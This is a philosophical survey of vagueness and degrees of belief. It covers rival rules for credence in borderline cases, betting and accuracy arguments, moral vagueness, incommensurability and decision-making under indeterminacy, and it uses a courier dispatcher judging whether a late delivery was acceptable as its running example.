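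He gives an example from mathematics. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle how many real numbers there are, and the continuum hypothesis is one answer. A mathematician whose credences in the hypothesis and its negation add up to 1 may wonder which is right and look for evidence. One whose credences add up to less than 1 will think talk of evidence is misguided and that both possibilities are worth developing.

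This explains what it is to *regard* a question as indeterminate. Field acknowledges the objection that we also want to know what makes a question indeterminate, and he replies that we can't expect a definition of indeterminacy any more than we can expect one of chance. But the dispatcher still needs a reason to treat the 20-minute delay this way and the smudged log differently.

### One credence for each precisification

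A supervaluationist could instead let the dispatcher's credence vary with the precisification. For the smudged log, the lowest and highest values are 0.5 and 1, matching the ends of Field's interval. Williams (2013) notes in *Probability and nonclassical logic* that people sometimes take supervaluationism to support such imprecise credences rather than low ones.

The two rules can give different answers. Suppose we are certain that the delay was 20 minutes, and somebody tosses a fair coin. The statement "the delay was acceptable if and only if the coin landed heads" is true on heads if the cut-off is above 20 minutes, and true on tails if it is below. Its credence is therefore 0.5 on every precisification. On Field's rule its credence is 0, because neither result of the toss would make it determinately true. 0.5 seems to me the better answer, but Field's defenders can reply that if there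 is no answer to whether the delay was acceptable, adding a coin toss shouldn't make a credence of 0.5 reasonable.

The AI researcher Jonathan Lawry also uses a pair of numbers, which he gets by putting probabilities on three-valued models, where a statement can be true, false or borderline. The lower number is the probability that the statement is true, and the upper number is the probability that it isn't false. For the smudged log these are again 0.5 and 1. But in the usual three-valued logic, "the delay was acceptable or it was not" is borderline when the delay is 20 minutes, so it also gets 0.5 and 1, whereas Field gives it a credence of 1.

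### A separate kind of partial belief

Schiffer (2003) thinks that ordinary partial belief follows the laws of probability but that vagueness-related partial belief doesn't. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, describes the vagueness-related kind as ambivalence. Someone looking at a man with thinning hair may feel pulled both towards calling him bald and towards calling him not bald, which feels different from guessing how a coin landed.

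Schiffer then uses this attitude to define vagueness. A statement is indeterminate if someone in an ideal position to judge it could rationally have a vagueness-related partial belief in it. Wright (2006) observes in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* that partial belief is everywhere and has no special connection with vagueness, so the definition is promising only if Schiffer has found a distinct kind. Schiffer also can't say that the ambivalent person believes there is no determinate fact, because that would make the definition circular. He has to distinguish vagueness-related partial belief from the ordinary kind by the rules each obeys.

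MacFarlane gives an example in which the rules do seem different. Suppose one coin is borderline shiny and another is borderline old, and we half believe that the first is shiny and half believe that the second is old. If these were ordinary credences of 0.5 in independent statements, our credence in both together should be 0.25. Yet it doesn't seem irrational to half believe the combination too. With five such statements, ordinary credence in the combination would fall to about 0.03, which seems much too low for a description that is borderline in every respect.

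Schiffer therefore uses the minimum rule from fuzzy logic, and his account has the same problems as that rule. For example, the dispatcher would have a vagueness-related belief of 0.4 that 22 minutes is acceptable and 18 minutes is not.

MacFarlane also finds an inconsistency. Schiffer's basic law says that a person's ordinary and vagueness-related beliefs in a statement and its negation, four numbers in all, add up to 1. MacFarlane imagines someone who is unsure how much hair Frank has and how tall Mary is. Applying the principles behind Schiffer's own examples to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" gives:

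- ordinary belief in the statement: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- ordinary belief in its negation: 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44
- vagueness-related belief in the statement: the smaller of 0.39 and 0.26, which is 0.26
- vagueness-related belief in its negation: the larger of 0.21 and 0.14, which is 0.21

These add up to 0.97 instead of 1. It seems we could fix this by working out the four numbers for each possible combination of hair and height, as if we knew it was the real one, and averaging the results. The numbers for each combination add up to 1, so their average does too. This method doesn't help with the 18-minute and 22-minute delays, because the dispatcher has nothing to average over.

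Field dislikes having two kinds of belief with separate laws. His own rule reduces to ordinary probability when a person is certain that a question has a determinate answer.

### Expected degree of truth

Smith wants a single kind of belief that covers both vagueness and uncertainty. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out his rule and criticises it. A person considers every way the world might be, multiplies its probability by how true the statement would be in that case, and adds up the results:

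degree of belief in p = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of truth of p in it)

The rule gives ordinary probabilities when nothing is vague, because every degree of truth is then 0 or 1. When nothing is uncertain, it gives the statement's degree of truth.

For the smudged log, Smith and a believer in hidden cut-offs both give "the delay was acceptable" a credence of 0.75, but they disagree about "the delay was acceptable or it was not". The believer in hidden cut-offs gives this second statement a credence of 1. On Smith's rule, it is fully true if the delay was 5 minutes and half true if it was 20, so the dispatcher should believe it only to degree 0.75.

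Keefe's main objection is that the rule doesn't let people with the same information differ in how strongly they believe a statement. Bob and Cam can both see exactly how tall Tek is, and Bob is a little more willing to call him tall. We would naturally say that Bob believes "Tek is tall" more strongly. But neither is uncertain about Tek's height, so Smith's rule gives both the same degree of belief, equal to the statement's actual degree of truth.

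One might reply that ordinary probability also relies on objective truth values. Keefe answers that in ordinary probability the person's own judgement enters through the probabilities of the situations, whereas in Tek's case only one situation is left and an objective fact determines the degree of belief. Smith could say that his rule describes what people *ought* to believe, so Bob or Cam is mistaken. He could also let them be uncertain about the degree of truth. Both replies make it important to know the correct degree of truth, which nobody has a way to measure.

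Keefe's other objections concern action. Smith understands a degree of belief in p as the strength of a tendency to act as if p were true, and he argues that a person can have only one such strength at a time. If a dog might be dangerous, nobody can both back away slowly and run off screaming. Keefe agrees that a person does only one thing, but doesn't think it follows that only one tendency produced the action.

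She adapts an example from Edgington about someone who wants coffee. Offered a series of drinks that changes gradually from tea to coffee, this person may not want any of the mixtures, even those that are nearly coffee. A basketball coach choosing players may instead prefer each borderline tall candidate to the next shorter one. If we say that the coach wants players who are as tall as possible, then the coach's beliefs about who is *taller* explain the choice, and degrees of belief in "he is tall" are not needed to explain it.

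Strengths of belief are also hard to compare across different words. To find out whether someone believes "this ball is red" more strongly than "this rabbit is big", we would have to ask which they would pick if they wanted a red ball and a big rabbit equally. Keefe thinks a forced answer might be arbitrary and show nothing about the person's state of mind.

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* also argues against combining the two sources into one number, because people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can rationally make different decisions. For example, one dispatcher knows that the courier was 20 minutes late, while another thinks the delay was either 5 minutes or 45, with equal probability. Both half believe that the delay was acceptable, but only the second has any reason to pay for a clean copy of the log. Smith can reply that they decide differently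 because they assign different probabilities to the possible delays. That seems right, but it means that the overall number leaves out information they need.

Keefe concludes that we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to supply a rule for belief. In a borderline case, people sometimes partly believe the statement, sometimes don't believe it, and sometimes just say that the thing is "F-ish", and she thinks any of these responses can be reasonable. She allows that the share of precisifications on which a statement is true may sometimes be a helpful model of someone's belief. Her view fits ordinary behaviour well, but it does little to help a dispatcher who needs a number.

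### Bets that nobody wins

The best-known argument that credences should obey the laws of probability uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose one bet pays €1 if the delay was acceptable and another pays €1 if it was not. The dispatcher will buy or sell each bet at a price equal to his credence. If both credences are 0.6, he will pay €1.20 for the pair and collect only €1. If both are 0.3, he will sell the pair for €0.60 and have to pay out €1. He avoids a certain loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

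Someone who follows Field's rule would sell both bets on a 20-minute delay for nothing. This guarantees a loss if exactly one of the bets must win, but perhaps neither wins if the delay was neither determinately acceptable nor determinately unacceptable.

Williams points out that the result depends on what the bookmaker does in such a case. For the smudged log, the fair price of the bet on "acceptable" varies as follows:

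| If the delay turns out to be 20 minutes | Fair price |
|---|---|
| Both bets lose | €0.50 |
| Each bet pays half | €0.75 |
| An umpire picks a cut-off at random and settles both bets by it | €0.75 |
| The bets are off and the stakes go back | €1 |

The last price is so high because the dispatcher can't lose. He either wins or gets his money back.

Jeff Paris proved a general result for bookmakers who pay a fixed share of a bet in each kind of case. According to Williams, a person is safe from a Dutch book exactly when their credences are a weighted average of the possible payments. Suppose the bets are on a statement and its negation. If both bets lose in borderline cases and truth works as supervaluationists say, the safe credences are the ones Field recommends. If each bet pays half, Smith's are safe. If both bets pay in full, it is safe to be certain of both statements.

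So the argument doesn't show that someone who thinks a bet may have no winner must have ordinary probabilities. It still rules out some credences. If both bets lose in borderline cases, a dispatcher who knows the delay was 20 minutes and has a credence of 0.5 on each side will pay €1 for the pair and get nothing.

Smith thinks it is irrational to make an ordinary bet on a statement that may be borderline, because nobody could settle it. He instead defends his rule with a bet that pays out in proportion to how true the statement is. Keefe finds such a bet unworkable, since the two sides would have no way to agree on the payment.

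### Accuracy without a true answer

Accuracy arguments compare a person's credences with those of someone who knows everything, usually by squaring the differences and adding them up. If the delay was acceptable, the ideal credences are 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "not acceptable". Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 then have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the error is the same if the delay was unacceptable. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.5 in both cases, so they are always more accurate, and it seems irrational to have 0.6 and 0.6.

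For a borderline case, we first need to know what someone who knew everything would believe. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, suggests that the answer might be one half, zero or one, and says there is some flexibility. If the ideal credences for a 20-minute delay are 0 and 0, Field's dispatcher has no error and Smith's has an error of 0.5. If they are 0.5 and 0.5, Smith's dispatcher has no error and Field's has an error of 0.5.

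Bradley explains that the accuracy and betting arguments both show that credences should lie "in between" the possible truth values, where each truth value stands for the credence a fully informed person would have. This result is useful because it turns a view about what a fully informed person would believe into a rule for people who know less, but it doesn't show which such view is right. Williams adds that the two arguments could conflict. If a fully informed person would half believe a borderline statement but a bet on it paid nothing, the same credence might be ideal for accuracy and still guarantee a loss.

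### Learning that the delay was acceptable

The rules also differ in how they handle new information. Suppose the dispatcher still can't read the log but learns that the delay was acceptable. The rules can then give different probabilities that the delay was 5 minutes.

If there is a hidden cut-off, learning that the delay was acceptable raises the probability that it was 5 minutes from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, by Bayes' rule. On Field's rule, the probability rises to 1, because only a 5-minute delay would have been determinately acceptable. With a separate credence for each precisification, it rises to 1 on those that put the cut-off below 20 minutes and stays at 0.5 on the rest, where delays of 5 and 20 minutes are both acceptable.

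For degrees of truth, Williams considers multiplying the probability of each situation by how true the learned statement is in that situation, then scaling the results to add up to 1. The 5-minute delay keeps its 0.5 and the 20-minute delay drops to 0.25, so the probability of the 5-minute delay rises to 0.67, as it does with a hidden cut-off. But the dispatcher's belief that the delay was acceptable is now 0.67 + (0.33 × 0.5), or about 0.83, so he isn't certain of what he has just learned. If he had already known that the delay was 20 minutes, learning that it was acceptable would have left his belief at 0.5. Williams calls this kind of result surprising.

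Field's answer may seem too strong, because people sometimes call a 20-minute delay acceptable. If a colleague read the log and told the dispatcher that the delay was acceptable, the dispatcher shouldn't be certain that it was 5 minutes. Field could reply that the dispatcher has learned only what his colleague said. That is reasonable, but most of what anyone learns about acceptability comes from what other people say.

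### Imprecise credence about exact statements

A person can lack an exact credence even when the statement is quite exact. Mahtani's example in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* is the statement that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. If pressed for a credence, you might say 0.352, but you could just as easily say 0.353. Many philosophers represent this state of mind by a set of credences, perhaps all those between 0.2 and 0.8.

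Such a set looks like the one the dispatcher gets from different precisifications, but it has a different source. Opening the cupboard would settle the question about the sardines and shrink the set to a single value, 0 or 1. If the dispatcher got a clean copy of the log and found that the delay was 20 minutes, his set would contain both 0 and 1, making it wider than before, when its lowest value was 0.5.

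Field considers whether his low credences might just be the lower ends of ordinary imprecise ones. He argues that they aren't, because his credences obey a law that the lower ends can break:

credence in (A or B) ≥ credence in A + credence in B − credence in (A and B)

Let A be "this fair coin will land heads" and B be "it will land heads if and only if there are sardines". If the credence in sardines ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the lowest values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for both together. The law requires the lowest value for "A or B" to be at least 0.9, but it is 0.6.

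Mahtani prefers to keep exact credences and say that the *word* "credence" is vague. She compares it with "resting heart rate". Your heart would beat at slightly different rates if you lay down in a cool room or sat in a warm one, and nothing makes one of these your true resting rate. She thinks you still have a resting heart rate, but it is vague which rate it is. It would be odd to deny that you have one, since doctors ask about it and use the answer.

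She then applies supervaluationism to "credence". On every way of making the word precise, you have exactly one credence about the sardines, so it is determinately true that you have an exact credence. But no number is determinately your credence. Anyone who found it evasive to say that "acceptable" has a cut-off in no particular place will probably find this evasive too.

The proposal does make some comparisons simpler. If you learn that your neighbour has no more than ten tins, your credence that she has at least one should go down a little. On Mahtani's account, it is true that your credence has gone down if it goes down on every precisification. Someone who uses sets of credences needs an extra rule for when one set counts as lower than another. They also face the question of why the range should stop at exactly 0.2, whereas Mahtani can say that it is vague which precisifications are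 permissible.

*Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) argues that credences are often vague to some degree, and that exact and imprecise probabilities represent two different aspects of them. *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy* questions whether it is merely indeterminate which exact probabilities a person has. It draws a parallel with language, suggesting that if our habits leave a word undecided between two meanings, we should say that its meaning is the set of both.

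Whichever of these is right, making "credence" exact would not make "acceptable" exact. Even if the dispatcher had a credence of exactly 0.5 that the smudged figure is a 5, there would still be no fact about whether a 20-minute delay is acceptable. If a contract set the limit at 18 minutes, he would be uncertain only about the smudged figure, but he might still have no exact credence about it.

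## Do moral and evaluative concepts have exact boundaries?

Whether an act was wrong can matter far more than whether a parcel was 20 seconds too late, and people who readily accept that "tall" has no exact boundary may find this harder to accept about "wrong".

Everyone who drives puts other people at some risk. Suppose a courier can save a customer an hour by taking a faster road, which increases the chance that he will kill a pedestrian. This leads to a sorites paradox:

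- Taking the faster road is permissible if it adds a risk of 1 in a billion.
- If it is permissible at some level of risk, it is still permissible when the risk is higher by 1 in a billion.
- Therefore it is permissible if it adds a risk of 1 in 10.

The argument has just under 100 million steps. Schoenfield (2016) gives a shorter one in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, about a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is hard to believe that any particular second makes the difference.

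Some moral theories give an exact cut-off. Schoenfield mentions a version of utilitarianism that always requires us to produce as much pleasure as possible. If we apply it to expected pleasure, the faster road stops being permissible at the exact risk where the expected loss outweighs the hour saved. On most other theories, it is hard to see where an exact line could come from.

### Are moral words vague in the way that "tall" is?

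Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that moral words show all the usual signs of vagueness. One person can be more honest than another, but not by an exact amount, even if we have counted every lie each of them has told. Some people are neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest, and one more white lie doesn't turn an honest person into a dishonest one.

"Cruel" and "wrong" can't be given an exact cut-off in the way that a follower of Kant might give one for honesty, at the first lie. A barely perceptible pinprick during an injection isn't cruel, and neither is a very slightly more painful one. Taking 5,000 millilitres of someone's blood for a test is wrong and taking one millilitre is fine, but no single millilitre in between seems to make the difference.

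The comparison between moral concepts and ordinary vague words is old. In lectures from 1704–5, the English philosopher Samuel Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that blend so gradually that even a skilled observer can't tell where one ends. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, reads him as an early epistemicist, meaning that he thought there was a line but people sometimes failed to see it.

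Schoenfield points out an important difference between redness and wrongness. Someone who has closely examined the colour of a Kidd's Orange Red apple won't lie awake wondering whether it is really red, but the courier might well lie awake wondering whether he did something wrong, even if he knew the exact risk.

This weakens the objection that it is silly to wonder about hidden cut-offs, since it doesn't seem silly to wonder whether a borderline act was wrong. Still, the courier lies awake wondering whether this particular act was wrong, and probably doesn't wonder how much risk, to the nearest billionth, would have made it wrong.

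### Moral realism and hidden cut-offs

Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Some, such as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, hold that there is always a fact about what we should do, even when we can't tell what it is. This view suggests that "permissible" has an exact boundary.

Realists also have a better account of what could fix such a boundary. Dougherty explains that they can say moral words work like the word "water", whose meaning depends on both how people use it and the nature of the substance. If permissibility is a single exact property, our use of the word only has to pick out that property, and the property provides the boundary.

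Williamson's explanation of why we can't find the boundary relies on meanings that shift with use. If the moral property fixes the meaning of "permissible", slightly different use wouldn't have moved the cut-off, so the explanation wouldn't apply.

A realist could keep Williamson's explanation by allowing the meaning of moral words to shift with use, but Schoenfield thinks this has an absurd consequence. She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them detailed surveys of how their community uses the word "permissible". They study the data overnight, find that the community's use of the word covers the abortion, and stop worrying.

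Such surveys would be a sensible way to settle whether someone is bald, but they seem a bizarre way to settle a moral question. They might matter as evidence of what other thoughtful people believe, but on this view they would settle the question just by showing what the word refers to. Supervaluationists who let use determine the range of precisifications have the same problem.

Other explanations of our ignorance don't fit moral realism very well either. Sorensen's relies on the claim that nothing makes a borderline statement true, but Schoenfield replies that realists never thought we learned moral truths through contact with whatever makes them true. Another proposal is that a sort of lottery determines which exact property a vague word stands for, and she asks why the result of a lottery should motivate anyone to avoid an act.

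Constantinescu objects to the epistemic view with the example of a therapist, Abe, who has promised to spend Saturday with his family but goes to help a patient in crisis. Staying with the patient for one hour is clearly permissible, and staying for eight is clearly not. On the epistemic view, the limit might be exactly four hours, so that Abe would act wrongly by staying a nanosecond longer. He would then have a moral reason to leave, one that even a perfect reasoner couldn't discover. Constantinescu thinks it makes no sense to call this a reason, since a reason has to be able to justify an act to somebody.

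Constantinescu considers the reply that a perfect reasoner *could* discover the limit through moral intuition. She would then praise Abe for leaving a nanosecond before the limit and blame him for leaving a nanosecond after it, which seems unfair. Constantinescu thinks it seems unfair because a tiny difference in the ordinary facts can't make a great moral difference.

I don't think this last point is very strong. One vote can decide an election. And an epistemicist can deny that crossing the line makes a great moral difference, because an act just past it may be very slightly wrong and deserve almost no blame. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne 2022) also defends the epistemic view against several recent arguments. I think the lack of a good explanation for our ignorance is the more serious problem.

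### Is the vagueness in the world?

Schoenfield concludes that if robust moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, the vagueness is in the world itself ("ontic" vagueness). Her test is whether the vagueness would remain if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language, one with exactly the words needed to describe how things fundamentally are. If it would, it doesn't come from our ignorance or our language. On this view, the courier's question could lack an answer even though morality doesn't depend on us.

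She reaches this conclusion by elimination and doesn't defend ontic vagueness directly. Many philosophers find the idea incoherent, and she accepts that they might take her argument as a reason to reject moral realism, or to deny that moral vagueness exists.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, argues that realists can still attribute moral vagueness to language. On his account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to move from judging an act wrong to blaming the person who did it. The word's meaning then depends on this role, not on which acts people apply it to. So a community that used "wrong" a little more leniently would still be talking about the same thing, and the anthropologist's surveys would be irrelevant.

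The word "wrong" can still be vague, because several exact properties might fit its role equally well. Suppose one covers risks above 1 in 10,000 and another covers those above 1 in 11,000. It is hard to believe that blame is a more rational response to one property than to the other, so nothing settles which one "wrong" refers to.

Schoenfield anticipated an account like this and argued that, if it were true, even a perfect language would contain vague moral words. Sud replies with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One means "electron" and the other means "quark", but nobody has decided which is which. Statements using these words can be indeterminate even if electrons and quarks are not vague. He therefore thinks that ontic vagueness requires vagueness in a language whose words all have settled references.

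That seems right, but his account requires many moral properties that differ only slightly from one another. Sud says that any realist who attributes moral vagueness to language must accept this. This is awkward for people who became realists because they thought there was one fact about what is wrong.

Constantinescu presents a dilemma specifically for non-naturalists, realists who think that moral properties can't be reduced to natural ones, such as causing pain. They have to say that permissibility is either vague or exact.

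If permissibility is vague, one explanation is that speakers' conventions don't cover every case, but then permissibility partly depends on speakers. Another is that permissibility covers an open-ended range of exact properties, as "blue" covers many shades. It then seems to be just a long list of those properties, and a naturalist can say that everything on the list is natural. If permissibility is exact, non-naturalists must accept either many nearly identical kinds of permissibility or moral facts that nobody could know.

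The step from covering a range to being reducible is the weakest part of the argument. Constantinescu admits that the exact properties on the list could also be non-natural, although he thinks this only leads back to the problems with exact properties. Someone who agrees with Schoenfield could also deny that permissibility is made up of narrower properties.

People who aren't realists can explain borderline cases differently. Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. They could say that a borderline case is one in which ambivalence is the right response. Constantinescu thinks this explains well why it seems wrong to settle hard moral cases by simply laying down a rule, since the considerations on both sides remain legitimate.

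### Moral uncertainty

A moral question can also be hard because we haven't found its answer. Suppose the faster road adds a risk of 1 in a million, and the courier is undecided between two moral theories. One allows any risk below 1 in 10,000 to save an hour, and the other allows none above 1 in 10 million. If his credence in the first theory is 0.6, his credence that the trip is permissible is also 0.6. This is moral uncertainty, and a good argument for one of the theories could remove it.

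Now suppose he is certain that the correct theory allows only "small" risks, and that 1 in a million is a borderline case of "small". If there is no hidden cut-off, more moral argument won't help him. Schoenfield insists that vagueness is different from ignorance. We don't know how many stars there are, but that doesn't make the number vague. Someone who thinks we are merely ignorant of what is permissible in borderline cases denies that there is moral vagueness.

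Most people are probably unsure which situation they are in. The courier might have a credence of 0.5 that the trip is determinately permissible, 0.2 that it is determinately wrong and 0.3 that there is no answer. On Field's rule, he would leave the 0.3 unassigned. Someone like Dworkin, who thinks there is always an answer, would have to divide that 0.3 between "permissible" and "wrong".

Disagreement isn't a reliable way to tell whether a moral question has no answer or an unknown one. Some realists, including Derek Parfit, have suggested that moral disputes may persist because the questions have no answer. Dougherty reports the objection that ideal judges would then agree that the case was borderline. People who argue about whether a one-year-old cat is still a kitten soon agree that it's a borderline case, but people who argue about capital punishment rarely agree that theirs is, and each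 side usually thinks the other is mistaken.

### Comparisons and the small-improvement argument

A word can be vague even when the matching comparison is exact. There is no exact height at which people become tall, but any two people are either the same height or one is taller. When a word depends on several things, the comparison can also be vague. In Dougherty's example, Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread over his head and Bert has 1,500 clustered above his ears. It seems vague which of them is balder.

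Many moral choices involve comparisons of this kind. Suppose a town can afford either a library or a safer road junction. The councillors know everything relevant about both, and neither seems better. We might conclude that the two are equally good, but the small-improvement argument suggests otherwise:

1. Neither the library nor the junction is better than the other.
2. The library with an extra €100 for books is better than the library without it.
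3. The library with the extra €100 is not better than the junction.
4. If the library and the junction were equally good, anything better than the library would be better than the junction.
5. So they are not equally good.

According to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, the philosopher Joseph Raz used this kind of test to identify options he called incommensurable, and he took it to show that they can't be compared.

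The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the library and the junction can be compared, but that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". If she is right, it is determinately true that neither is better and that they aren't equally good.

In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome thinks "better than" is vague in such cases, so the argument fails at its first step. On his view, it isn't determinately true that neither option is better, because the library is better on some precisifications of "better" and the junction is better on others. An epistemicist could also reject that step, because one option might be better without the councillors knowing it.

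Broome has two arguments against parity and admits that neither is conclusive. He considers a series of libraries with larger and larger budgets. The smallest is definitely worse than the junction and the largest is definitely better. If Chang is right, some in the middle are definitely on a par with it. But it is surely vague where being on a par ends and being better begins. For a library on that border, it would be definite that it is not worse than the junction, but not definite that it is not better. Broome once proposed a "collapsing principle", on which an advantage like this is enough to make something definitely better. The library would then be definitely better, so it wouldn't be on the border.

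Broome now accepts an exception to the principle from the philosopher Luke Elson, whose *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* argues that the principle is either false or empty. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't care how large they are beyond that. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better, which would make it definitely large rather than borderline. Broome replies that the example is highly contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

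Broome's second argument is that options in the middle of such a series seem to get steadily closer to being better. Vagueness explains this easily, because each larger library is better than the junction on more of the ways of making "better" precise. The steady progress would be harder to explain if a whole stretch of libraries were on a par with the junction.

Chang objects that Broome assumes we can arrange the options along a single spectrum. We can do this with libraries that differ only in their budgets, but it is much less clear that we can arrange all possible banking careers by how close each is to being better than a career in interior design. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, gives a model that allows for both vagueness and incommensurability. Broome's arguments support vagueness when we vary one thing at a time, but they don't rule out parity in general.

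### Conflicts between values

Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, agrees with Broome and gives a simple model of how the indeterminacy could arise. Someone can donate goods to an arts charity, which would produce 20 units of artistic value, or to a homeless charity, which would produce 25 units of relief from suffering. If A is the weight of artistic value, then

overall value = A × artistic value + (1 − A) × relief from suffering

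Williams supposes that A is between 0.4 and 0.6 and that there is no fact about exactly where. In the last column, the arts charity gets a bonus worth one unit overall.

| Weight of artistic value | Arts charity | Homeless charity | Arts charity with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The arts charity is better only if the weight is above about 0.56. The bonus lowers that threshold to about 0.53, so the arts charity is better on more of the permissible weights, but it is still indeterminate which charity is better. We would expect this from the small-improvement argument. A bonus of more than 7 units would make the arts charity better on every permissible weight.

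Someone who thinks there is one correct weight but doesn't know what it is could use the same table, so the table can't show whether a conflict between values involves indeterminacy or moral uncertainty.

Chang argues against treating hard choices as cases of vagueness. Suppose Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can toss a coin and think no more about it. Someone who has to choose between joining the resistance and looking after his mother can't settle the matter that way, and he may go on wondering whether he chose rightly.

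Williams replies that nothing important depends on where Jack puts Herbert. He imagines a machine that scrambles a woman called Alpha so thoroughly that it is indeterminate whether she is the same person as Omega, who steps out. Before going in, Alpha can have a holiday on condition that Omega does hard labour to pay for it. This is a fair bargain if they are the same person, but otherwise Alpha is exploiting a stranger. Tossing a coin to decide would be callous, and Alpha could reasonably keep worrying about it afterwards.

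He attributes the worry to how she had to decide. She had no grounds for treating Omega as herself, and someone else in her position could have made the opposite choice in the same way. So she has to admit that her method is unreliable, even if she thinks it gave her the right answer. This is a good reply to Chang's example, and it also fits the courier. His sleepless nights don't show a hidden fact about whether he did wrong, because a borderline case can be worrying when a life is at stake.

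### Words that depend on several considerations

Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they both describe and evaluate things. "Harmful" is also thick, and "acceptable" and "reasonable" work in a similar way once the context supplies some standards. Their vagueness is partly about degree, and often also about which considerations count.

Dougherty's example is "morally responsible". Suppose a clearly responsible person is rational, governs herself and can act for moral reasons, and Jones has only some of these capacities. He may be a borderline case even if he has each capacity either completely or not at all, so the vagueness need not come from small differences in how rational he is.

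"Acceptable" can be vague both about where the cut-off lies and about how much each factor counts. Suppose a parcel arrives 12 minutes late and its box is badly scratched, though the contents are fine. If the scratches don't count, the delivery is acceptable under 90% of the candidate cut-offs from 10 to 30 minutes. If they count as much as another 15 minutes of lateness, the parcel is in effect 27 minutes late, and the delivery is acceptable under only 15% of the cut-offs. Even an exact limit of 20 minutes wouldn't settle whether the delivery was acceptable, because that would still depend on how much the scratches count.

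The average of the two figures is about 53%, but using it means giving equal weight to counting the scratches and ignoring them. An even spread of cut-offs along a scale of minutes was hard to justify. Deciding how much weight each list of relevant considerations should get is harder, because the lists don't lie on a scale.

Some disputes about what a moral concept covers may also have an answer. People who disagree about whether a frightening film harms children may disagree about its effects, which a study could measure, or about whether being frightened is a harm in itself. The second question might have a moral answer that neither side has found, or the meaning of "harmful" might leave it open. Even if they agreed that fright is a harm, it could still be vague how frightened a child has to be before the film counts as harmful.

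## How should one act when it is indeterminate whether an outcome is acceptable?

The customer who waited an extra 20 minutes asks for her money back. The dispatcher can decline to say whether the delay was acceptable, but he still has to decide whether to refund her, because doing nothing means keeping her money.

Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, studies choices like this using Peter van Inwagen's Cabinet, an imaginary machine that leaves it indeterminate whether Alpha survives as Omega. In Williams's version, Alpha cares only about herself, and a broker makes her an offer before she goes in. If she invests about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands of dollars. If she declines, she can spend the money on a party.

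### The broker's offer

Williams assigns a score of −100 to a life that ends at the Cabinet. Further years of life add 100, riches add 100, and a party adds 10.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

In a comparison case, a machine has a 50% chance of leaving Alpha unharmed and otherwise destroys her and builds somebody else. Investing has an expected utility of 0 and rejecting −40, so she should invest. The same holds whenever her chance of survival is above 10%.

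Alpha knows exactly what the Cabinet will do to her body and memories, but there is no fact about whether the result counts as survival. Investing is better on every precisification on which she is Omega, and rejecting is better on all the others. She can't average their payoffs because she has no probabilities for the two columns.

Suppose the broker repeats the offer many times with different prizes, wiping Alpha's memory each time. She might respond in four ways:

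- She always invests, however small the prize.
- She always rejects, however large the prize.
- She invests only when the prize is above some threshold. If she treated the indeterminacy like a 50% chance, she would invest whenever the riches were worth more than 20 points.
- She is inconstant, sometimes investing and sometimes rejecting when the offer is exactly the same.

Williams defends inconstancy, which looks like the least rational of these, by ruling out the other three. He assumes first that a selfish person should care about Omega's welfare if and only if she *is* Omega, and second that classical logic holds and every statement, even a borderline one, is true or false. If Alpha always rejects, she gives Omega's welfare no weight, which is right only if Omega is someone else, so she treats an indeterminate case as definite non-survival. If she always invests, she treats it as definite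 survival. A threshold makes sense if Omega's welfare counts at a discount, but Williams thinks the best justification for the discount is that "Alpha is Omega" is partly true, which conflicts with his second assumption.

The argument should persuade only people who accept both assumptions. Derek Parfit rejected the first, because he thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. Epistemicists can accept both and still expect a threshold, since they think Alpha is merely ignorant of whether she will survive. The case against always rejecting also seems to overlook very cautious people, who might turn down every offer without believing that Omega is someone else, just as people who refuse to fly needn't believe that their plane would crash.

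### Caprice and Randomize

If inconstancy is reasonable, there should be a rule that leads to it. One candidate, which the philosopher Brian Weatherson named Caprice, permits any act that is best on at least one precisification. The agent has one set of beliefs and desires for each precisification and may act on any one of these sets. Alpha may therefore invest or reject.

Under Caprice, an agent could still act on the same precisification every time or have a private threshold, because the rule doesn't require her to vary her choices. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the agent chooses at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. A dispatcher who followed this rule would call a 20-minute delay acceptable half the time and a 15-minute delay acceptable three-quarters of the time.

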